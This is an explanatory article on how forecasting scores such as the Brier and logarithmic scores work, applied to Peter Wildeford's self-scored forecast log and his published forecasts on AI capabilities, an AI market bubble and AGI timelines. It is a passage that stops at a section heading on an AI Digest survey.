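# Peter Wildeford's yearly AI predictions and how they scored

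## Who Peter Wildeford is and how probability forecasts are scored

Peter Wildeford is a competitive forecaster and AI policy researcher who publishes forecasts about how capable AI models will be by some date, how much AI companies will earn, and what governments will do about AI. Each forecast has a probability. Some appear in yearly lists, which Wildeford later scores. How much readers can learn from the scores depends on some simple mathematics that is easy to get wrong.

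Wildeford and Marcus Davis founded Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on animal welfare, global health and AI policy, and ran it as co-chief executives from 2018. Rethink Priorities (2024) announced in July that Davis would become sole chief executive and Wildeford would stay on to work on AI. Wildeford also co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that Rethink Priorities sponsored, and served as its Chief Strategy Officer. Before that, Wildeford worked as a data scientist in healthcare, finance and logistics, according to IAPS's profile *Peter Wildeford*.

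By mid-2026 Wildeford was Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network (AIPN), which lobbies Congress to prepare for very advanced AI. *Peter Wildeford*, a mentor page from the AI safety research training programme MATS, gives that title. AIPN's sister body, the AI Policy Institute, also lists Wildeford as its Head of Policy and IAPS as a past job. The forecasts mostly appear in Wildeford's Substack newsletter, The Power Law, which had launched by 31 January 2025, when Josh Blake shared the announcement on Bluesky. In *Peter Wildeford's Shortform*, Wildeford described it as "forecast-driven analysis" of AI, national security and emerging technology. Its readers include Scott Alexander. *Open Thread 419*, a post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, congratulated Wildeford on finishing first of 2,975 in the blog's yearly forecasting contest.

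### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be scored only if it has a definite event, a deadline, a probability, and a rule for resolution, which means deciding whether the event happened. "AI will get much better at coding next year" therefore can't be scored. Here is an invented example that meets all four requirements: "There is a 70% chance that by 31 December METR will have published a time horizon above 100 hours for at least one AI model." METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50% success rate in METR's tests.

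Even this forecast has a weakness, because its outcome depends on METR's testing schedule as well as on AI progress. If a company releases a strong enough model in December and METR doesn't test it until February, the forecast resolves as "no", though a model with the required ability existed before the deadline.

Revenue forecasts have a similar problem. Forecasts about AI companies often concern annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If one newspaper reports a company's December revenue as $2 billion and another reports it as $2.5 billion, the annualised figures are $24 billion and $30 billion. A forecast that the company will pass $27 billion is then true or false depending on the newspaper, so a good resolution rule specifies the source in advance.

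Forecasters also misread questions. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* describes an example from the blogger's own entries in the Astral Codex Ten contest. The contest asked whether Argentina's poverty rate would be lower in the first half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. The blogger thought this unlikely because living standards rarely change much in so short a time. But the question was about a published index, which can move quickly from one reading to the next, as this one did.

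Organisers apply the rule in a contest, but forecasters who score themselves may recall what a vague phrase meant more generously than a stranger would. Wildeford also works for a group whose case to Congress looks stronger if AI advances quickly. That is a reason to give more weight to items an outsider could check, though it is not evidence of bias in any particular resolution.

### The Brier score

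The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasting. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the forecaster was completely certain and wrong every time.

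Suppose a forecaster gave 90% to an event that happened, and 30% and 60% to two that did not. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, so the score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.153. Someone who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25, whatever happened. Most of this forecaster's penalty comes from the 60% forecast, which was only slightly on the wrong side of 50%.

Shading a forecast does not pay under this rule. If a forecaster believes an event has probability $p$ but states $q$, the score they should expect is

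$$(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

and the first term vanishes only when $q = p$. The second term is a floor that depends on the question. For an event that really is a coin flip the floor is 0.25. At 70% (or 30%) it is 0.21, and at 90% (or 10%) it is 0.09.

So a mediocre score can come from hard questions as well as from bad judgement. Metaculus, a platform that pools the forecasts of thousands of people, made this argument after critics described its record on AI as near chance. Over 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, its pooled community forecast scored 0.207. A constant 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. Metaculus staff pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%. (They were defending their own product, but this part is arithmetic that anyone can redo.)

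Many AI forecasts concern a quantity, such as revenue or a time horizon, and forecasters often give only a median, the value they think the result is equally likely to land above or below. A median is a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25 whichever side the result lands on, so a list of medians alone has no useful Brier score. To get one, the forecaster has to add a range or probabilities for several thresholds. Metaculus collects a full probability curve for such questions and in effect averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. On 88 AI questions of this kind, its community forecast scored 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range, a much clearer win than on the yes-or-no questions.

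### The logarithmic score

The main alternative takes the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, and scores it as minus the natural logarithm of that number. A forecast of 90% for an event that happens costs 0.105. The three forecasts in the worked example average 0.459, against 0.693 for saying 50% each time, so on ordinary forecasts the two rules tend to agree. They part ways over confident mistakes:

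| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, so a forecaster who goes from 90% to 99.9% risks little extra penalty. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Someone who says 99.9% ten times and is right nine times gets a Brier score of 0.10, which looks excellent, but a logarithmic score of 0.692, almost the same as if they had said 50% every time.

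Which rule is fairer depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone who relies on a 99.9% forecast that turns out wrong may have made no preparations, and the logarithmic score's heavy penalty reflects that. But under that score, one careless forecast can outweigh the rest of a year's list. Metaculus's own data include an example. Alongside its community forecast, Metaculus published a weighted version that moved the pooled forecasts towards the extremes to correct for human caution. On AI quantities, the two scored about the same under the averaged Brier measure, but the weighted version did worse on the logarithmic score. A Metaculus researcher attributed the difference to overconfidence on the worst questions, which the adjustment had amplified.

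### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, one groups the forecasts by probability and counts how many in each group came true.

A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Suppose 34 of 100 questions turn out "yes". Ann knows only the base rate, which is how often events of this sort happen in general, so she says 34% every time. She is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.224. Ben says 90% on 30 of the questions, and 27 of those events happen. He says 10% on the other 70, and 7 happen. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores 0.09 because he distinguishes the likely events from the unlikely ones.

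The Brier score splits neatly along these lines:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \text{separation} + \text{base-rate uncertainty}$$

Separation measures how well a forecaster distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. Both forecasters have a calibration error of zero and face the same uncertainty, 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.224. Their scores differ only because Ann's separation is zero and Ben's is 0.134.

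Base rates are still often a good starting point for a forecast, and crowds neglect them. One question in the Astral Codex Ten contest was whether Google, Meta, Amazon, Tesla or X would be accepting cryptocurrency as payment at the end of 2025. Entropic Thoughts reasoned that even if 5% of large technology companies began to accept it, the chance that at least one of those five would be among them was only about 23%. The crowd's forecast was higher, and would have been justified only if nearly one in five large technology companies accepted it. This was one of the questions on which the blogger beat the crowd by the widest margin.

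### Why a raw score needs a comparison

Entropic Thoughts also lists the blogger's Brier scores from nine contests, which range from 0.12 to 0.28. These scores don't track skill alone, because some contests had harder questions than others. In the contest for the last quarter of 2024, the blogger placed 17th out of 378 with a score of 0.23. A better score, 0.21, placed only 138th out of 2,087 in that year's Astral Codex Ten contest. The blogger's best score, 0.12, came in a contest with much easier questions, where the crowd's combined forecast scored about 0.07.

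One fix is to divide by the score of some reference forecast on the same questions:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\text{Brier of the reference}}$$

A skill of zero means the forecast did no better than the reference, and a negative skill means it did worse. The Metaculus community forecast on AI has a skill of 17% against a constant 50% forecast. The blogger scored 0.21 in the 2025 Astral Codex Ten contest, which is a skill of about −24% against the crowd's 0.17. The blogger still placed 218th of 4,557, which suggests how hard a crowd is to beat.

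A list that the forecaster wrote lacks this protection unless someone else forecast the same questions at the same time. A forecaster who fills the list with near-certainties at 99% will score close to zero without telling readers much. This can happen unintentionally, because people naturally write questions about things they follow closely.

Timing also makes scores harder to compare. Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it was in place, so someone who updates as news comes in gets credit for later, better-informed forecasts. A forecast that Wildeford publishes in January and leaves unchanged doesn't get this benefit. A score of 0.18 on unchanged forecasts may therefore reflect more skill than the same score on a platform where people update all year.

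### How little a short list proves

Suppose a forecaster publishes ten forecasts at 80%, is perfectly calibrated, and the events are independent of one another. Eight should come true on average. The chance that exactly $k$ come true is

$$\binom{10}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{10-k}$$

and adding this up from $k = 0$ to $k = 6$ gives 12%. So about one time in eight, a forecaster with no fault at all will see six or fewer events happen. With six hits the Brier score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28, which is worse than saying 50% to everything.

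Luck can also make forecasters look better calibrated than they are. Suppose an overconfident forecaster's "80%" events really happen 60% of the time. Eight or more out of ten will still happen about 17% of the time, making the forecaster look well calibrated or even a little cautious. Ten forecasts are too few to distinguish this forecaster from a calibrated one, but a hundred are enough, because a calibrated forecaster would see 60 or fewer of them come true only about four times in a million.

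Real lists fall between those sizes and mix probabilities, so the group at each probability is even smaller. Metaculus simulated results for its own 64 questions, assuming the community forecast was perfectly calibrated, and nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than the real score of 0.207.

All of this assumes independence, which is probably the weakest assumption for AI forecasts. A time horizon, a benchmark score and a company's revenue all depend partly on how fast AI advances in general. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had missed in the same direction. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it,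 and so did Todd. Those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders, and they did so only slightly.

Suppose a short list has ten events, each forecast at 80%, and there is a 75% chance that AI advances at roughly the pace the forecaster expects. If it does, each event has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise, each has a 50% chance. The 80% forecasts are still correct (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8), but the chance of six or fewer successes is 22%, compared with 12% if the events were independent. Adding more items to the same year's list would not fix this, because an unexpected pace would affect them all. Lists from several years help more, as long as the surprises differ from year to year.

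## The yearly lists and Wildeford's own scoring

No yearly list or scorecard by Wildeford was accessible for any year through 2026. Reletter's directory entry for his newsletter, *The Power Law*, shows four issues from roughly December 2025 to March 2026, when a 2026 list would normally appear, but none is a prediction list. The entry also describes the newsletter as twice weekly, so it probably omits other issues from that period.

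The best evidence of how Wildeford does self-scoring (deciding and publishing how one's own forecasts turned out) is an older spreadsheet log, whose first 99 forecasts run from 5 November 2020 to 5 February 2021. These forecasts show how Wildeford handled bad misses, changes of mind and doubtful outcomes, and they include enough numbers to compute a score. None is about AI, so they can't show how well Wildeford forecasts AI.

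The log is unsigned, but it is almost certainly Wildeford's. Its columns and labels match those of a second spreadsheet, which Wildeford signed with an earlier surname, Hurford.

### The score

Each row has a date, an event, a probability, an outcome and a Brier score, and sometimes a short note. Thirty-five forecasts are about whether, around the end of his first term, Donald Trump would resign, try to pardon himself, or be impeached, convicted, removed or barred from office. Ten are about his Twitter account and ten about the price of bitcoin. Most of the others are about elections, the pandemic and stimulus payments.

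The 99 squared gaps add up to 17.64, so the Brier score is 17.64 / 99 = 0.178. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Forty of the events happened, and someone who knew that in advance and said 40% every time would have scored 0.241. Wildeford's score is clearly better than both, though neither is hard to beat.

Calibration was weaker:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Average probability | Came true |
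|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | 32 | 5% | 4 (13%) |
| 11–30% | 24 | 21% | 6 (25%) |
| 31–50% | 11 | 43% | 7 (64%) |
| 51–69% | 11 | 59% | 8 (73%) |
| 70–89% | 13 | 75% | 8 (62%) |
| 90–99% | 8 | 94% | 7 (88%) |

This looks like overconfidence. If every probability had been correct, the expected Brier score would have been 0.136. Forty of the forecasts were at 10% or below, or at 90% or above. The less likely outcome should have happened in about two of those, but it happened in five.

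If the events were independent, luck alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But they were far from independent. All five surprises were about Trump, and two of them (winning the 2024 nomination and winning the presidency) were nearly the same event. So I think this is moderate evidence that Wildeford was overconfident about Trump in early 2021, and weak evidence of anything broader.

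### Hits and misses

| Forecast | Date made | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump completes the term | 6 Jan 2021 | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| Bitcoin reaches $100,000 by the end of 2024 | 7 Jan 2021 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Bitcoin reaches $60,000 by 1 April 2021 | 7 Jan 2021 | 12% | Yes | 0.77 |
| Twitter bans Trump before 20 January | 8 Jan 2021 | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |
| Trump is elected president in 2024 | 14 Jan 2021 | 2% | Yes | 0.96 |

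Wildeford made the first of these forecasts on the day of the attack on the Capitol, and noted that 95% was much higher than conventional wisdom. The next day Wildeford gave a 2% chance that Trump would resign and a 5% chance that he would be removed under the 25th Amendment, and neither happened. Wildeford raised the probability of impeachment from 30% on 6 January to 60% on 7 January and 80% on 13 January, the day the House impeached Trump.

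Wildeford's long-run bitcoin forecast was right, though the price first passed $100,000 in December 2024, only weeks before the deadline. Wildeford also made a three-month forecast, giving an 80% chance that the price would be between $21,000 and $54,000 on 1 April 2021, but it was higher.

Wildeford gave a 5% chance to a Twitter ban before 20 January, 15% to a ban on that day, 50% to one later in the year and 40% to no ban. The ban came on the same day as the forecast, and Wildeford noted, "Wow! I guess I was overconfident here". The probabilities also add up to 110%, although only one of the four outcomes could happen.

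Wildeford's largest miss was the 2024 election. He gave Trump a 15% chance of being on the Republican primary ballot, 7% of winning the nomination and 2% of winning the presidency. Together, these three forecasts account for 14% of the log's total penalty. They imply a 47% chance of nomination if Trump ran and a 29% chance of victory if nominated, which were reasonable at the time, so most of the error was in the 15%. Wildeford wrote no note on what went wrong.

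New information sometimes made the forecasts worse. On 14 January, Wildeford gave a 41% chance that seven to twelve Republican senators would vote to convict Trump. On 26 January, Wildeford gave a 71% chance of 53 to 56 total votes for conviction and only an 8% chance of 57 to 63. Just five Republicans had sided with the Democrats that day in a vote on whether the trial was constitutional, which probably explains the change. Seven Republicans voted to convict, for a total of 57 votes.

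### Checking the resolutions

When a probability changed, Wildeford usually added a new row marked as an update and left the old one in place, so embarrassing forecasts such as the 30% on impeachment still count. Wildeford also went back to old forecasts, which people who score themselves often leave unresolved, and resolved two with end-of-2024 deadlines on 1 January 2025, four years after making them.

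At least one resolution is wrong, however, and the error is in Wildeford's favor. In January 2021, Wildeford forecast where Trump would rank in C-SPAN's next survey of historians, giving 90% to the bottom two, 95% to the bottom three and 99% to the bottom four. The survey, published that June, ranked Trump 41st of 44 presidents, fourth from the bottom. Wildeford correctly marked the bottom-two forecast wrong but mistakenly marked the bottom-three forecast right. Correcting this raises the Brier score from 0.178 to 0.187 and the number of surprises among the most confident forecasts from five to six. The error seems accidental, since Wildeford recorded two other misses that were at least as bad.

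Other outcomes depended on what Wildeford had meant. Wildeford gave a 30% chance to a new COVID variant that "requires updating existing vaccines" by the end of 2021, and resolved the forecast as "yes" in February 2021. American regulators didn't authorise an updated vaccine until August 2022. A stricter reading would have improved the Brier score on this item from 0.49 to 0.09, but the "yes" allowed Wildeford to note a win over conventional wisdom.

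Wildeford also gave a 60% chance that direct stimulus payments would total at least $2,000 per person by the end of 2021. Congress approved $1,400 in March 2021, and he reached $2,000 by adding the $600 it had approved in December 2020. He probably meant to include both payments from the start, because a companion forecast was about whether the total would exceed $600. Still, a resolution rule written in advance would have made this clear.

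The comparisons with conventional wisdom are the hardest part of the log to check. Wildeford claimed seven wins and three losses, but didn't record what probability conventional wisdom gave. One row does include betting odds. Wildeford gave 5% to the Senate expelling Josh Hawley or Ted Cruz by the end of February, and bet $10 to gain $500, which implies a probability of about 2%. The Senate expelled neither, so the betting odds were slightly more accurate than Wildeford's forecast. Contests allow such a comparison on every question, so their results are easier to interpret. Epoch AI's *how well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress* reports one such result, Wildeford's 14th place among 421 in a survey about AI in 2025.

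### How the choice of questions affects the score

Wildeford chose all the questions, and how a forecaster divides up an event can change the average score a lot. For the Senate trial, Wildeford split the number of Republican votes to convict into eight ranges and gave each a probability. The correct range got 31%. Another 25% went to 17 or more votes, enough for a conviction and far from the actual result. The eight rows still average 0.074, which looks excellent, because seven of the eight ranges were bound to be wrong and most had low probabilities. Equal probabilities for all eight would have scored 0.109, which is the fair comparison, and by that standard Wildeford did only moderately well.

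The scores also differ by subject. The 35 forecasts about Trump's impeachment and possible removal average 0.115, compared with 0.234 for the ten on bitcoin and 0.31 for six on COVID cases, deaths and vaccines. This may be partly because the Constitution makes it hard to remove a president, so low probabilities were usually safe, while prices and case counts can change quickly. AI revenue and benchmark scores are more like prices and case counts, but six or ten related forecasts from one winter are too few to predict how Wildeford would do on them.

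Wildeford used the same method to score other people's predictions. The signed spreadsheet lists 29 political predictions by the cartoonist Scott Adams, of which Wildeford scored 25. Their average score was 0.31, which is worse than Adams would have got by saying 50% every time. Wildeford found the predictions by searching Twitter and Google, so they may not be a fair sample of what Adams predicted. The scoring fits an argument by a guest, apparently Wildeford, on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people should trust commentators for their record of past predictions more than for a Harvard degree. In February 2021 Wildeford gave a 30% chance that anyone at the New York Times would publish at least 20 falsifiable predictions with odds within a year, and later judged that nobody had.

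### Why AI forecasts are harder to self-score

Scoring an AI forecast takes more judgement than scoring a forecast of a Senate vote. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts by many people, including one from Wildeford that may or may not come from a yearly list. Wildeford wrote that no data centre of one gigawatt or more was operating yet, but that it was "very likely we will see fully operational 1GW data centers before mid-2026".

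This prediction has a deadline and a fairly clear event, but no probability. If "very likely" meant 80%, a success would score 0.04 and a failure 0.64. If it meant 95%, the scores would be 0.0025 and 0.90. The wording also doesn't specify whether a campus of several buildings counts as one data centre, or whether the gigawatt covers only the computers or also the cooling.

Taylor's verdicts on other people's forecasts show how much such choices can matter. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judged this "False in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines of code as a measure. Someone scoring their own forecast could honestly choose that measure and perhaps reach the opposite verdict.

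Selection matters for AI forecasts too. Taylor found that the forecasts about 2025 in the roundup mostly overestimated AI's capabilities, whereas Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Taylor's partial explanation is that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Wildeford's yearly lists involve a similar selection, so even an honest scorecard would depend on which questions he had found interesting that January.

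## Single forecasts in essays and posts

Wildeford has also published single forecasts outside the yearly lists, in Substack essays and on Bluesky. These usually include reasons, but not always a probability. The most fully argued are in *AI is probably not a bubble*, an essay Wildeford (2025) announced on Bluesky on 29 October 2025.

### The bubble forecast

Wildeford gave roughly a 30% chance to an AI-driven market correction within three years, with AI-heavy stocks falling more than 20%. He gave about 55% to a milder path in which OpenAI renegotiates its deals and raises money on terms that dilute existing shareholders, but AI capabilities keep improving and justify continued investment. He thought this path would lower expectations without crashing the market, so the two outcomes seem mutually exclusive. That leaves about 15% for everything else, including OpenAI meeting its commitments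 in full.

The case for worry starts with OpenAI's finances. Its annualised revenue rose from $200 million in March 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, but it had committed to spending far more, including $300 billion over five years on cloud computing from Oracle. Its 2024 loss and projected losses through 2028 total $116 billion, about five times what Uber or WeWork lost. OpenAI also planned to grow yearly revenue from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years, and Wildeford cited Epoch AI's finding that no US company had done this in under seven. The plan requires revenue to multiply by about 2.15 each year, which is slower than the tripling OpenAI had managed since 2023, but such growth usually gets harder as a company gets bigger.

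If OpenAI falls short, circular financing could spread the damage. Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys chips from Nvidia and computing from Oracle, which also buys Nvidia's chips. Wildeford compared this to a car company lending customers the money to buy its cars, which works as long as they repay. The comparison slightly understates the risk, because a car company has thousands of borrowers who mostly don't default together, while Nvidia is relying on one very large customer whose failure would also reduce demand for chips. Wildeford's stronger point was that OpenAI accounts for a minority of AI investment, and that Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon can pay for data centres out of existing income.

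Wildeford thought that if AI was a bubble, it would resemble the railway bubble of the 1840s more than the dot-com bubble. Dot-com failures such as Pets.com lost money on every sale. Britain's railway investors were right about the technology but built too much of it. Parliament authorised more than 8,000 miles of line between 1844 and 1847, rival companies laid parallel routes, and thousands of investors lost fortunes in the crash. Telecoms companies similarly overbuilt fibre-optic cable around 2000, after spending $600 billion in five years.

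Wildeford thought AI was a safer investment than the railways because customers were using new data centres as soon as they opened, and because operators can switch chips to other work. But the first railways were also busy and profitable, and their profits attracted the money for later ones. Wildeford also argued that, unlike railways, AI could eventually automate the whole economy, and cited METR's time horizons as evidence that this was plausible.

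Readers objected to both the financial and the technical parts of this argument. One pointed out that a company's value depends on future profits, not revenue. Several companies sell very similar models, and Cursor, a coding tool, can switch between Claude, GPT and Gemini. Competition could wipe out profits even if AI transforms the economy. Wildeford had said the key question was whether capabilities would improve fast enough to pay off before the debts came due. If this reader is right, the stocks could crash even if capabilities improve on schedule. This is the best objection to the essay and a reason to put the chance of a crash above 30%.

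Another reader objected to the use of METR's figures, arguing that a 50% success rate is far too low for automating a job and that getting from 50% to 99% is a different kind of problem from getting to 50%. The reader also thought METR's tasks were too narrow to represent the economy. METR (2026) partly supports this last point, reporting that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that about a third of the tasks in METR's main collection have public solutions, which models have almost certainly seen in training.

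The objection has held up less well for software itself. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in its 2026 update *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI can often complete very large programming jobs if the results are easy to check. That supports Wildeford's expectation of revenue from coding more than it supports the hope of automating everything else.

### Why the bubble forecast is hard to resolve

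The 30% forecast has a probability and a deadline, late October 2028, but it doesn't name an index for "AI-heavy stocks". Nvidia's shares can fall 20% in weeks while a broad technology fund falls much less. Even the Nasdaq Composite, a US index with many technology companies, fell more than 20% from a peak in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2025. If every such fall counted, 30% would be much too low, so the outcome depends mostly on which falls count as "AI-driven".

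The 2025 fall shows how hard those words are to apply. In January, Nvidia lost 17% of its value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. The Nasdaq's fall passed 20% only in April, after Trump announced large tariffs. For a similar fall in 2027, Wildeford's forecast would get a Brier score of 0.49 if the person resolving it blamed AI and 0.09 if they blamed tariffs.

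The 55% path is defined even more loosely. It has no stated deadline, and Wildeford's examples include some commitments being "renegotiated downward" or OpenAI going public at $300 billion instead of $500 billion. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts will probably renegotiate some of them.

In December 2026, the crash forecast still has almost two years to run. A qualifying fall could already have happened, but Michael Parekh's *AI: The Week AI Asked Itself to Slow Down, and Nobody Did* (2026) gives little sign of one. Parekh described Wall Street in mid-September as rotating between investments instead of selling, even after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. This is only one commentator's account of one week. The evidence on capabilities is much better, and the milder path has held up there. METR's figures rose from just under five hours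 for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

### The Claude 4.5 forecast

On 7 October 2025, Wildeford forecast that METR would find a time horizon of two to four hours for Claude 4.5. He disagreed with people who said GPT-5 had proved the end of scaling, the practice of improving AI by using more computing power and data. He proposed projecting the existing trend and comparing the projection with METR's result. This forecast is a much better test than the bubble forecast because an outside organisation publishes the number.

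Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only Claude 4.5 model available at the time. METR's figure for it was 113 minutes, according to a commenter in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, so the forecast missed by only seven minutes. If horizons double every seven months, as METR originally found, that is about 18 days of progress, or about nine at the faster pace of 2025. The miss was about 6%, and METR writes in a note on the limits of its measurements that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

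The result also fits Wildeford's broader claim fairly well. Sonnet 4, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.5, came out about four months earlier and had a horizon of 68 minutes. That implies a doubling time of about six months, slightly faster than the original trend. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Sonnet 4.5, at 137 minutes.

The forecast still misses if a generous scorer waits for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November. That model's 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, a miss in the other direction. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that METR had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, so a few successes or failures could move the result noticeably.

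METR also revises its figures. tdko reported that METR had fixed a modelling problem, which reduced some recent models' horizons by 10–20% and cut Opus 4.6's from 14.5 hours to 12. A cut proportional to Opus 4.6's would put Opus 4.5 at 3 hours 59 minutes, just inside Wildeford's range. A resolution rule would have needed to name the model and specify whether later corrections count. Wildeford also gave no probability for the range, so the forecast has no Brier score.

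### AGI and automated science

Wildeford's longer-range forecasts also draw on METR's work. In *Forecaster reacts*, Wildeford (2025) analysed the paper in which METR introduced time horizons. METR had extrapolated its trend to month-long tasks and expected AI to manage them between late 2028 and early 2031, according to a passage quoted in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*.

Such dates depend heavily on the doubling time. The best model in the paper had a horizon of about one hour. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away. AI would reach that horizon in mid-2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or in mid-2027 if each takes three and a half months, roughly the pace that Redwood Research gives for 2025.

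Wildeford mainly cautioned that software skills probably overstate progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. Automated tests can check code quickly, so models get plenty of clear feedback in training, whereas most real work is messier. One reader replied that forecasters focus on software because AI that codes well speeds up AI research, which could then improve all the other skills. This reply is strong if coding limits the pace of research, but weaker if computing power or months-long experiments do.

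Another reader complained that an exponential looks the same at first as an S-curve, which later flattens. No flattening had appeared by April 2026, when Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including time horizons. The critic who wrote *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* had also objected to forecasts based on straight lines on graphs, but added "It looks like I was wrong!" in a 2026 note.

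A forum comment from mid-2025, probably Wildeford's, describes a forecast based on METR's paper with a median of 2030 and less than a 10% chance of 2027. The commenter conceded that the forecast allowed for too little uncertainty about which curve to fit.

By October 2025 Wildeford was less guarded. "The hype crowd was wrong," Wildeford posted on the 15th. "We're not getting AGI in 2027." Anthropic had made the best-known prediction that AGI would arrive by then. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts that the company told the US government in March 2025 to expect "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Wildeford also rejected the opposite view, that progress had stopped. Wildeford's forecast can't be confirmed before the end of 2027, and even then people will disagree about what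 counts as AGI.

Wildeford gave a more precise forecast on 2 November. He called Anthropic and OpenAI's talk of automating science within three years too aggressive, and gave a 90% interval of 4 to 20 years. If the other 10% is split evenly between the two ends, he saw a 5% chance of it happening before November 2029 and a 5% chance of it happening after November 2045 or never. He therefore gave the companies' three-year timeline less than a 5% chance. Although his interval is wide, its lower end is a confident claim that the companies are wrong.

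It is also more confident than some well-informed people would have been. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's leading expert in every field by the end of the year. Such an AI could presumably automate science, so Cotra thought that was about as likely within one year as Wildeford thought it was within four.

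Other forecasters have since moved towards earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism in 2025, followed by a sudden reversal among many experts in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using the AI for coding. Redwood Research's estimate for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%. If that happened, Wildeford's lower limit of November 2029 would look late, although automating AI research is not the same as automating science.

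Wildeford's Bluesky posts up to mid-November 2025 contain no revision of the interval, and a later revision would not change how the original scores. Todd's finding that events AI company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months offers some support for the interval. Stretching three years by the same factor gives three to nine years, and all but the first of those years fall within Wildeford's interval. However, the rule is based on short-term predictions and may not work over a decade.

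### What single forecasts can and can't show

Unlike one-line entries in a list, essays let readers check a forecaster's reasoning as well as the result. If AI stocks crash because competition destroys profits, the event Wildeford gave a 30% chance will have happened, but mostly for a reason the essay neglected.

Posts can also show a forecaster changing their mind. In October 2025 Wildeford recalled making fun of OpenAI's Sam Altman in February 2024 for wanting $7 trillion. Altman was now planning 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033, which Wildeford thought would cost at least that much. "We're not laughing now", Wildeford wrote. The admission is welcome, but Wildeford's joke didn't include a probability, so nobody can measure how far off it was.

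Of the five single forecasts discussed here from October and November 2025, only the Claude 4.5 forecast has clearly resolved, and it was a near miss. The larger problem is that single forecasts don't form a fixed set, and nobody has a full count of the others Wildeford made in essays, posts and interviews. Suppose a forecaster gets 20 of 40 such forecasts right, and people are three times as likely to repeat a hit as a miss. Then 75% of the forecasts that people repeat will be hits, though the forecaster was right only half the time.

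Cotra's forecasts show the advantage of answering a fixed set of questions. In December 2024 Cotra answered a survey about the end of 2025, and later reviewed the results. Cotra predicted about $17 billion in annualised revenue for leading AI companies, but the survey's organisers put the actual figure at $30.5 billion. Cotra was also somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, so reporting only the revenue forecast or only the benchmark forecasts would have given the wrong impression.

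A forecaster who publishes a fixed list can still update. Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. A month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that the software forecasts already felt "much too conservative", but the original numbers remain in place for scoring.

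## Results in contests scored by other people

The best outside check on Wildeford's AI forecasts is his result in a survey about the end of 2025, which Cotra also answered. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, set the questions, and the organisers judged the outcomes. Wildeford came 14th of 421 entrants and Cotra third, according to Epoch AI.

### The AI Digest survey on 2025

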